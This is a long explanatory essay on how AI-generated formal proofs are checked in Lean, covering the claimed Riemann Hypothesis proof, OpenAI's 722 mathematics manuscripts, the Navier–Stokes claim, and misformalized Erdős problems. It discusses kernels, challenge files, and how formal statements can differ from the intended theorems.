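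Sutherland then exported the result to a 61.6-gigabyte file containing the finished definitions and proofs but none of the code that built them. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same file. This matters because a malicious proof could have altered the output during compilation. Maier reports that a build in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the computer, produced an identical export.

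Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and so did the University of Waterloo mathematician Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. An AI system from the same company therefore both found the proof and operated the checkers, which would be a serious problem if people had to take the reports on trust. However, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work without Claude, because Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof, with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for each file, and Rubinstein published his scripts.

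### Comparing the statement with the theorem

The last theorem in Alpöge's library reads `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. On its own, that line proves very little. Consider this file:

```
namespace Main

def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial

end Main
```

Lean accepts it, and the theorem looks the same as Alpöge's. But inside the `Main` block, the name `RiemannHypothesis` refers to the new definition, which is trivially true. A redefinition like this could be in any file of a 17-million-line library.

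To rule it out, members of the community wrote a separate challenge file, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Sutherland's version includes all five theorems. The file is short and uses nothing from Alpöge's library, so a person can read it and be sure which definition of the hypothesis it uses.

A program called Comparator then compares the challenge with Alpöge's library, following steps described on the software directory Ecosyste.ms. It exports the challenge and the submitted proof separately, then checks that every definition the statement depends on is the same in both exports. For the Riemann Hypothesis, it checks `RiemannHypothesis`, then `riemannZeta`, then whatever `riemannZeta` uses, and so on down to the foundations. It also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and finally sends the proof to the kernel.

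Comparing the definitions exposes the trick in the example, which comparing the names alone would have missed. Once Lean has exported everything the five statements depend on, the challenge has 51,692 declarations and takes up 351 megabytes, even without its proof. People had to read only the short challenge file, but they were also relying on years of review of the Mathlib definitions it depends on.

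The comparison succeeded in both Comparator and con-leche, an independent checker with its own code for matching statements. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

Rute has recommended writing a challenge file even after a proof is finished, because it gives readers an easily inspected version of the statement. Here the challenge file is better still because people other than the prover wrote it.

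### Could the proof exploit a fault in Lean?

Buzzard's last question was the hardest to settle because Lean's developers had fixed at least seven soundness bugs in one month that summer. The table shows the state of the checks on the evening of 20 November, as Sutherland recorded it, and what others reported over the next two days.

| Check | 20 November | By 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom report for the five theorems | Three standard axioms only | Rubinstein got the same result |
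| Replay of all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel | Accepted | Rubinstein got the same result |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s | Rubinstein got the same result |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted, five files only with a higher step limit | No change |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s | No change |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | Maier lists con-ron as accepting |
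| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the older library | No change |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels, on the full export | Running | Still running, according to Maier |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed, kernels running | Still running, according to Maier |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support a reflexive type in Alpöge's library, not because they had found a mistake. A reflexive type is one whose values can be built from functions that return values of that same type, such as a tree with one branch for every natural number. A checker should stop when it meets a type it does not support, because guessing could let a false proof through.

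Accounts of the unfinished runs conflict. On 21 November, the Lean community blog listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier wrote that the kernel runs over the full export had not produced a result by the following morning. The two may have been describing different people's runs. A little later, Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reported that all the kernels had accepted the proof. The conflict makes little difference to the theorem, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every file in two separate replays. By 26 November, a shorter proof of the same five theorems had also passed every kind of check that was unfinished on the original.

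Alpöge's files were compiled with Lean 4.33.1, which has known faults. Lean's developers had fixed bug 14576 before that version, but the string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits found was still in it. That fault can produce a false theorem only through native evaluation, which adds an extra axiom to Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses. Sutherland and Rubinstein both found only the three standard axioms.

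A fault discovered later in the 4.33.1 kernel would not by itself undermine the proof either. Any checker that can read Lean's export format can check an exported proof, whichever version of Lean built it. Nanoda, which uses no code from Lean's kernel, accepted the export. ITHome reports that checkers written in C# and Java accepted the proof too. A false proof would have had to exploit a bug in each of these programs.

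The extra checkers mattered because, as Maier notes, some of the code uses tactics that skip the usual checks in Lean's front end and leave the kernel as the only safeguard. The Collatz disproof used such tactics too.

The structure of the library also gives some evidence against an exploit. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an author who could prove False would not need 17 million lines. Trail of Bits used an exploit to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in only a few. ITHome reports that volunteers in a project called rh-trim looked for code that the final theorems did not use, but could cut only about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The theorems therefore seem to depend on most of the library. This makes a crude exploit unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a bad lemma deep inside the library, because everything built on that lemma would also look necessary.

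### Checkers with a proof of their own

Con-leche and con-ron differ from the other checkers because each comes with a formal proof, assuming set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. They need such an assumption because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean's logic is free of contradiction has to assume something that Lean cannot prove.

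The usual way to prove the logic consistent is to interpret each type as a set and each term as a member of that set, then show that every rule respects this interpretation. The proposition False becomes the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so no correct application of the rules can produce one. This argument depends on the axioms of set theory being consistent, as do the foundations of most of modern mathematics.

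Werner's translation gave this kind of assurance only about the logic, whereas the proofs for con-leche and con-ron are about the checkers themselves. If con-leche had skipped an argument as Lean's kernel did, and therefore accepted a proof of False, the theorem about con-leche would be false and nobody could have proved it honestly.

Some things still have to be trusted. Someone had to check the soundness proof with another tool, and someone had to make sure that it states the right property. Sutherland built con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, so the program he ran depended on Lean's compiler and runtime, which a proof about source code does not normally cover. Nanoda has no such soundness proof, but it doesn't rely on Lean's compiler or runtime. A compiler fault that made con-leche accept a bad proof would be unlikely to affect nanoda as well, so the two are more useful together than either is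 alone.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. He had produced it with colleagues and Claude. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines and a more readable one about 300,000. An ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new version in one or two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

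Deleting unused code alone could not have achieved this. Sernau described expanding the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplifying it, and then packing the result back into definitions. This exposed repetitions that file boundaries had hidden. Some parts needed different mathematics, and he eliminated one of these, a portion connected with Vandiver's conjecture in algebraic number theory. Rh-trim had already found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the original. The rest built the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked.

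The smaller size made the slow checks practical. Rubinstein ran Comparator in its strictest mode on the compact edition. After five hours, it confirmed that the theorems matched the challenge file and that six kernels accepted the proof: Lean's default and paranoid kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. His cluster did not allow the sandbox that Comparator normally uses, but Sutherland ran the same checks inside one and got the same result.

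The shorter proof adds some evidence beyond these verdicts. Any obscure bug that the original relied on would have had to survive a rewrite that removed more than 99 per cent of the code and replaced parts of the argument. But the same company and AI model produced both versions, and the second was based on the first, so it is not independent in the way a new proof by another group would be.

### Correct, but not yet understood

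Sernau warned, as quoted by ITHome, that no mathematician had read even the short version all the way through. Claude wrote all of its code and documentation. So by the end of November people had very strong evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone could explain why it was true.

Rubinstein has made one of the most careful attempts to find out. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, he wrote a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, in the style of classical number theory. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. In it, he derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. He proves the estimates from the published literature, but only reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses. He proves none of these outright, and he identifies what he takes from the Lean code.

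A reader can treat the guide's thirteen unproved hypotheses as gaps in the explanation, to the extent that the Lean development supplies what the guide leaves out. In an ordinary paper, they would mean that the author had no proof. Studying a theorem from a guide alongside a Lean development is new, and probably more comfortable, because mathematicians can work on the parts that interest them without worrying that the whole argument will fail.

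According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, other people had produced two written accounts of the proof, 1,687 and 1,155 pages long, by the start of December. AI systems wrote much of the text, and no human had yet completed an independent review. Root.cz mentions minor technical and terminological objections to the proof, but no documented error that would overturn it.

On 29 November the company Axiom announced an extension of the method to the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields, which are counterparts of the zeta function for larger number systems. The code compiled in an independent check, but the theorem depends on three additional axioms, each meant to express a result from the literature. Someone still has to confirm that each axiom matches the result it cites. Alpöge's theorems did not need this confirmation because they rest only on Lean's standard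 axioms.

A checker's verdict also doesn't settle who, if anyone, should receive the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a solution. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet and general acceptance by mathematicians, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. No paper was out by early December, so an award could hardly come before the end of 2028. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

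### Do proofs still need readers?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on the idea that formal proofs would make software reliable. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, find mistakes and use the theorem in their own work, rather than merely because a proof exists. The three expected nobody to do this for a long, tedious proof that a program was correct. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED".

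The Riemann proof is nearly a thousand times longer than that, and many mathematicians believed the theorem within days. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" when Alpöge announced it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. After running the first checks, Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being "fishy" was about zero. This is strong evidence that people can reasonably believe a theorem without first reading its proof.

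But the belief still came from a social process. Experts had reviewed Mathlib's definition, and other mathematicians had built on it. Dozens of people repeated the build, while others wrote competing checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, the public site that tests these checkers, has an open call for more proofs that a good checker should reject. People scrutinized the definitions and the checkers, which thousands of other results also use. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that hardly anyone will study a huge proof that matters for only one result, but they did not foresee that so many proofs would share a small part that people did want to study.

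Their argument remains stronger on what mathematicians gain from reading. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that someone who has worked through a paper should deeply understand why the result is true. He thought it very likely that a proof that passed the computer's check would satisfy him too, but added, "I have to do the work."

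It is also stronger for programs, which were the authors' real target. Mathematicians have discussed the Riemann Hypothesis since 1859, and its formal statement fits on one line. A program's specification is often much longer, and sometimes only the people who wrote it have read it.

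## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Readers had to match each Lean file with a different paper. This was harder than matching the Riemann Hypothesis with its formal statement, which took one line and used definitions that experts had already reviewed.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers and warned that some results without a formal proof might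 be wrong.

### Counting the formal proofs

Buzzard says on the Xena blog that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. Later in the same post he refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, and says that for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports a third figure, from OpenAI's repository, of approximately 42 per cent of the main results.

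The 42 per cent can't refer to families, because 42 per cent of 372 is 156, far fewer than Buzzard's 290 theorems. If each manuscript has one main result, 42 per cent is about 302 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after three retractions, which is close to Buzzard's figures. Buzzard doesn't explain why he gives 325 papers but 290 theorems. Some papers may give alternative proofs of the same theorem, or OpenAI may have added more formal proofs between the two counts.

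Subtracting the 38 from the 290 leaves about 252 main theorems with a formal proof, or 35 per cent of the manuscripts if each has one main theorem. None of the three figures above gives this share. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. If full verification means a formal proof of the main theorem, the share without it was closer to two thirds.

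Even 252 may be too high. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the papers, nobody had yet applied the tests he recommends for AI-generated Lean code, although he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail. Formal proofs were also scarcer in some fields than in others. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts close to his specialty in number theory and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

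### Paper 194 and its corollary

Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture is about local rings, which describe a shape algebraically near a point. Each local ring has a multiplicity, a whole number that measures how far the shape is from being smooth there. A smooth point has multiplicity 1, and a point where a curve crosses itself once has multiplicity 2. Lech conjectured that if one local ring extends another in a well-behaved way, called flat, the larger ring's multiplicity is at least as great as the smaller one's.

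The paper claims this in full generality, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls formalizing the corollary an impressive achievement in itself and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the paper's main theorem. His impression is that the company published what it had while some formalizations were incomplete.

The Lean file that states the corollary is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, the tool that checks whether a library proves exactly what a separate file states. Comparator compares Lean code only with other Lean code, not with the paper. It could therefore correctly accept the proof of the corollary, and a reader who saw that result next to the paper's title would wrongly conclude that the theorem advertised in the paper had been verified.

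Proving a corollary may give little support to the theorem it follows from. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, every odd number greater than 7 is the sum of three odd primes, because one can subtract 3 and apply the conjecture to the result. But a proof of the statement about odd numbers would leave Goldbach's conjecture open. If Corollary 5.4 is instead a step toward Lech's conjecture, the kernel has checked that step, and the rest of the argument exists only in prose.

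### Three retractions in a day

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said it had found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that experts had detected it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

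A formal proof of the main theorem would almost certainly have caught this mistake. If a calculation loses a minus sign, the next line no longer follows, and the kernel rejects it. Lean also makes it harder for an error to spread, because a file that uses a result from another paper must either import a proof of it or take it as an explicit assumption. But code like paper 194's might not have caught it, since the mistake could have been in a part of the argument the code didn't cover.

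Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have held back the three papers OpenAI had to retract. Those three are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but they are only the ones found on the first day, so they are weak evidence of the real error rate. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He was most concerned about the papers without Lean proofs.

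Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. These failures don't affect a theorem with a complete formal proof, but they matter for the other manuscripts. A model that attempts 4,000 problems will produce some wrong arguments that look right, and knowing how often that happens would help readers judge how far to trust an unchecked paper.

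### What the Hodge conjecture means in Lean

Even when the code states the right theorem, someone still has to read the definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, submitted to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Mathlib.

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes that polynomial equations define over the complex numbers. Topologists attach algebraic objects called cohomology classes to such a shape, which roughly record its holes. Each smaller shape inside it that is also defined by polynomials has a class, and the cycle class map sends the smaller shape to that class. Every class that comes from a smaller shape passes a certain test from calculus, and the classes that pass are called Hodge classes. Hodge conjectured that every Hodge class is a combination, with fractions as coefficients, of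 classes that come from smaller shapes.

That last sentence would be short in Lean too, but Mathlib doesn't yet have the cycle class map, so somebody has to define it first. If the definition accidentally sent every smaller shape to zero, the formal conjecture would be false and easy to disprove. If instead the definition of a Hodge class were so strict that only zero qualified, the formal conjecture would be trivially true. In both cases the final statement would look identical to the correct one.

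People can find such mistakes by reading the 10,000 lines, or by using the definitions to prove facts that mathematicians already know. Solomon Lefschetz proved the first interesting case of the conjecture in 1924. Formally proving that case and some standard properties of the cycle class map would rule out both of the mistakes above, much as Mathlib's theorems about the zeta function give evidence that its definition is correct. There is already some demand for definitions like these, since OpenAI's October release includes a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a class of shapes called CM abelian varieties.

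### What Axiom's proof says about its definitions

The theorem statement for Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The file that contains it imports over 900 files with more than 250,000 lines in total, including about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions.

Buzzard's remark that the proof is the best evidence for the statement depends on mathematicians already accepting the classification, the theorem that every finite simple group is isomorphic to (has the same structure as) a group on a particular list. A successful proof rules out mistakes in the formal statement that would make it false, but not those that leave it true. The table gives some invented examples of both kinds. Several involve the alternating groups, the groups of even rearrangements of *n* objects, which the list should include from *n* = 5 onwards.

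| Mistake | Effect on the formal statement | Would a proof expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, gives a group with one element | False, because the real Monster is missing | Yes |
| The alternating groups start at *n* = 8 | False, because the group for *n* = 7 is missing | Yes |
| The alternating groups start at *n* = 7 | Still true, because the two missing groups appear elsewhere on the list under other names | No, but it does no harm |
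| The alternating groups start at *n* = 4 | Still true, but the list contains a group that isn't simple | No |
| A group counts as listed if it has as many elements as a group on the list | Still true but much weaker, since different simple groups can have the same size | No |

The last mistake is unlikely, because Mathlib already contains reviewed definitions of simple groups and isomorphism. The definitions of the sporadic groups are a greater risk, because most of those groups aren't in Mathlib. Axiom's proof gives little evidence that each of these definitions specifies exactly one group.

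A second theorem could fill most of this gap by showing that each sporadic definition describes a single simple group of the right size. A computer can list the 7,920 elements of the smallest sporadic group, but the Monster has about 8 × 10^53, so confirming its size would take a substantial proof. Until someone proves such a theorem or reads the definitions, Buzzard's remark is probably right, but mainly because there is so little other evidence.

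The argument is even weaker for OpenAI's new theorems. Before Axiom started, mathematicians knew that the true classification could be proved and that the proof was very hard, but nobody knows this about a new result. If the formal statement is accidentally easier than the one in the paper, a successful proof won't reveal the mistake.

### Navier–Stokes with a force

A month before releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a Lean formalization showing that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, here meaning that its speed grows without limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to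 find the proof, and another model took 17 more hours to formalize it.

The main equation is:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f
```

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, *p* is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, and *f* is an external force on the fluid. A second equation expresses the condition that the fluid can't be compressed.

The Clay Institute asks for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D in its official description. According to A and B, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever if there is no external force. The fluid fills all of space in A and follows a pattern that repeats in every direction in B. According to C and D, which cover the same two settings, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever.

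Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI says its result establishes statements C and D of the problem. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the fluid in OpenAI's construction starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. Hales accordingly lists the formalized theorem as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup".

The Clay Institute's wording therefore permits the force. But A and C could both be true, if fluids broke down only when a force kept pushing them. If the formal statement of OpenAI's theorem matches C, the theorem answers the official question but doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without a force.

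Anyone comparing the formal statement with the official one should check that it requires the force *f* to stay smooth at and after the time *T* when the flow blows up. A statement that required *f* to be smooth only before *T* would look almost the same but be vastly easier to prove. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up at *T*, put it into the equation, and define the force as whatever makes the two sides equal. Ordinarily that force blows up at *T* too. The difficulty is finding a flow whose force stays smooth at *T* and afterwards. In OpenAI's flow, several terms of the equation become enormous but cancel, so the force remains smooth.

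The Lean version should also include the official statement's other conditions. For example, the force in C must fade quickly at great distances, and the conclusion must rule out every smooth solution of bounded energy, which is a stronger claim than that one flow blows up.

It isn't clear who has checked all this. The community checks that de Moura described tested the proof, not the wording of the statement. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a reader asks how certain the result is. Another replies that a mistake in coding the statement is more likely than a bug in Lean, and that someone has "presumably" checked the statement by now. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute has said only that the problem was "apparently" solved and that the proof needs analysis and verification.

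The best endorsement comes from seven formalization experts, who write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that there now seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct. They don't say who compared the Lean statement with the Clay wording, or how. With so many specialists interested in the result, someone would probably have found a crude mistake within weeks, but a published comparison of each condition would be better evidence than the absence of complaints.

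### A correct theorem with a doubtful paper

The formal proof can establish the theorem even if the written proof contains mistakes. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the written proof, for example in an estimate in Lemma 8.6.

A lemma with stronger conditions is a weaker lemma, because it applies in fewer cases. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because the kernel checks that the stronger conditions hold wherever the Lean proof uses the lemma. But Lean has not checked the lemma as printed, so a mathematician who wants to use the printed version in another paper can't cite the formal proof for it.

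*Unit* (2026), which describes a type checker, proposes making such differences easier to see by having a formal proof closely follow a detailed written proof, with one formal definition for each named notion and one formal declaration for each lemma or step. A reader could then compare the two side by side. This is only an aid to reading, because two proofs can have the same outline and still state different things.

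Comparing a Lean statement with its paper also requires a paper that people can follow. Avigad and colleagues call the written Navier–Stokes proof "mostly incomprehensible" and most of the write-ups in the October release impenetrable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI garbage. When a paper is that hard to read, specialists may end up relying on the Lean statement to learn what the paper claims, which leaves them nothing independent to check the statement against.

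### The dispute over mass formalization

Avigad and colleagues published their post ten days after OpenAI's release, in response to calls to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They share the goal and want AI to help, but think a rushed attempt would waste money and could set the field back by decades.

Avigad and colleagues mainly argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people use it. In February, the company Math, Inc. used AI to generate Lean code for a theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team tried to clean up the code, found that it wasn't worth the effort, and started again with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect little lasting value from Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They say that many paper-and-code pairs in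 OpenAI's release "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

Others want to formalize mathematics much faster. On 8 September Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate "all known math into formal code", and asked people to imagine the next trillion lines. Recent progress makes this more plausible than it sounds. Hales mentions a January preprint by Josef Urban on producing 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, and a project at Meta that had formalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks by May.

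Fast verification also has practical value because new mathematics now arrives in batches of several hundred papers, far more than referees can read. A paper without a formal proof may have to be retracted, as some of OpenAI's were. Mathematicians have begun to adjust. Lance Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University held back one of his results on fluids because its Lean verification had not finished.

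The two sides partly have different theorems in mind. Even an ugly formal proof is worth having when a result is new and uncertain, and Avigad and colleagues accept that Lean played a key role in convincing people about Navier–Stokes. For old, secure theorems, the main benefit of formalization is a library that people can build on, so quality matters more than speed.

They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." This seems too strong for proofs, because someone can replace a bad proof without changing the theorem, as Sernau and his colleagues did with Alpöge's 17 million lines. The claim is much more plausible for definitions. A wrong definition changes the meaning of every later theorem that depends on it, usually without an error message, and correcting it can break all the proofs that used it.

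## Erdős problems whose formal statements were easier than intended

A formal statement can be short and use only well-reviewed definitions, yet still differ from the intended problem. Many of the documented cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He left more than a thousand, most of them about whole numbers and networks. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on the Erdős Problems website, and contributors to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository translate them into Lean so that anyone's AI system can attempt them.

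### Two versions of problem 124

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Boris Alexeev had given it the statement from Formal Conjectures, and it found a proof within hours.

The problem is about numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 in some base. In base 3 these are 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on, the sums of distinct powers of 3. Given several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most one such number from each base. Erdős assumed that every base is at least 3 and that the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

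The answer is yes, and the proof is short. The powers of all the bases can be listed in increasing order, with *d*⁰ = 1 included once for each base. By Brown's criterion, a known result, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from this list, using each entry at most once, if the first entry is 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. For any entry *m* greater than 1, the powers of each base *d* below *m* add up to at least (*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The total over all the bases is at least *m* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so the list meets the criterion.

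The argument needs the small powers, especially the 1s. In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996), Burr, Erdős and colleagues posed a harder version without them. In Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, this version fixes a number *k* of at least 1, allows only the powers of each base *d* from *d*^*k* upwards, and requires that the bases have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and *k* = 1, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, so you can't make 1, 2 or 5. The conjecture is that in every such case all large enough numbers can be made, and the short argument doesn't prove this.

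Erdős stated the easier version in two 1997 problem collections. The Lean statement followed that wording but, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the repository, also included an unintended hypothesis. Aristotle's proof did not use this hypothesis, so it fully answers the 1997 question.

Nobody knows whether that was the question Erdős meant to ask. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, and Bloom took this omission as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant what he wrote in 1997 without noticing how easy it was.

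Buzzard first asked in the thread for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement, "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved something Erdős asked in at least one source. He compared its difficulty to that of competition problems and said the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He also warned against reading much into the fact that the problem had been open for thirty years, since he had put it on the website without trying to solve it. Google DeepMind now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with only the easier one.

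### Errors in the Lean and errors in the text

In problem 124, the Lean statement was close to Erdős's text, and any serious mistake was in the text. Mistakes in the Lean statement are more common. Contributors to the repository have fixed 291 misformalizations, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts by where the mistake arose. At the translation level, the formalizer mistranslated a clear informal text. At the underspecified level, the text omitted something that experts would have understood. At the source level, the text itself didn't say what its author meant.

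| Level | Type of error | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean's syntax misread | 9 | A misplaced bracket in Erdős problem 1054 |
| Translation | Lean or library convention misread | 103 | The wrong kind of partition in Erdős problem 274 |
| Translation | Hypothesis missing, or "for all" and "there exists" misapplied | 140 | Erdős problem 944 fixed a graph's vertices before asking whether the graph exists |
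| Underspecified | Unstated convention missed | 23 | A trivial case left in Green's problem 58 |
| Source | Wording changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" lost from Erdős problem 918 |
| Source | Mathematical mistake in the original | 1 | An upper limit missing from Erdős problem 728 |

Problem 1054 concerns a function *f* on the whole numbers and asks whether the ratio *f*(*n*)/*n* gets arbitrarily large. In simplified form, the wrong and right versions were:

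```
limsup (fun n => f n / n = ⊤)    -- wrong
limsup (fun n => f n / n) = ⊤    -- right
```

The symbol `⊤` stands for infinity here. With the bracket in the wrong place, the question becomes whether the ratio itself is infinite for infinitely many *n*. A ratio of two whole numbers is never infinite, so a prover could answer no without showing anything new about *f*.

Errors caused by library conventions are harder to spot because the Lean often reads just like the English. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the *i*th coefficient to be odd for every *i*. In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number *i*, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

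Problem 274 asks whether a group can be split into more than one coset (a shifted copy of a subgroup), all of different sizes. The formalizer used Mathlib's notion of a partition, which for subgroups only requires the parts to generate the whole group together, not to cover it. For example, in the numbers 0 to 5 with addition modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the group, so they would have counted as a partition even though neither contains 1 or 5.

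Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of the first set plus some member of the second must be composite. The Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. When *N* is 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer is no. Green meant the question for large *N*, as number theorists would assume.

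Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 errors that people found, or 87 per cent. Their share of all errors is probably lower, because source errors are harder to find. Someone who knows Lean can find a translation error by comparing the code with the text. When the error is in the source, the code and the text agree, so a reviewer has to know what the mathematician was trying to ask.

### Why a prover's successes contain so many bad statements

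The problems a prover solves can include many flawed statements simply because these are easier to prove or disprove. Training the prover on flawed statements could add to their number, but the effect doesn't depend on training.

As an invented example, suppose a repository has 1,000 formal statements, 50 of which are easier than intended. A prover settles 45 of the easy ones (90 per cent) and 19 of the 950 faithful ones (2 per cent). So 45 of its 64 successes, about 70 per cent, don't settle the intended problem, although only 5 per cent of the statements were flawed. The table compares this example with two variations, also invented.

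| Invented scenario | Easy statements settled | Faithful statements settled | Share of successes that answer the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover settles 2% of faithful statements | 45 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 70% |
| Prover settles 50% of faithful statements | 45 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 9% |
| Prover settles 2%, after reviewers have removed 40 easy statements | 9 of 10 | 19 of 950 | 32% |

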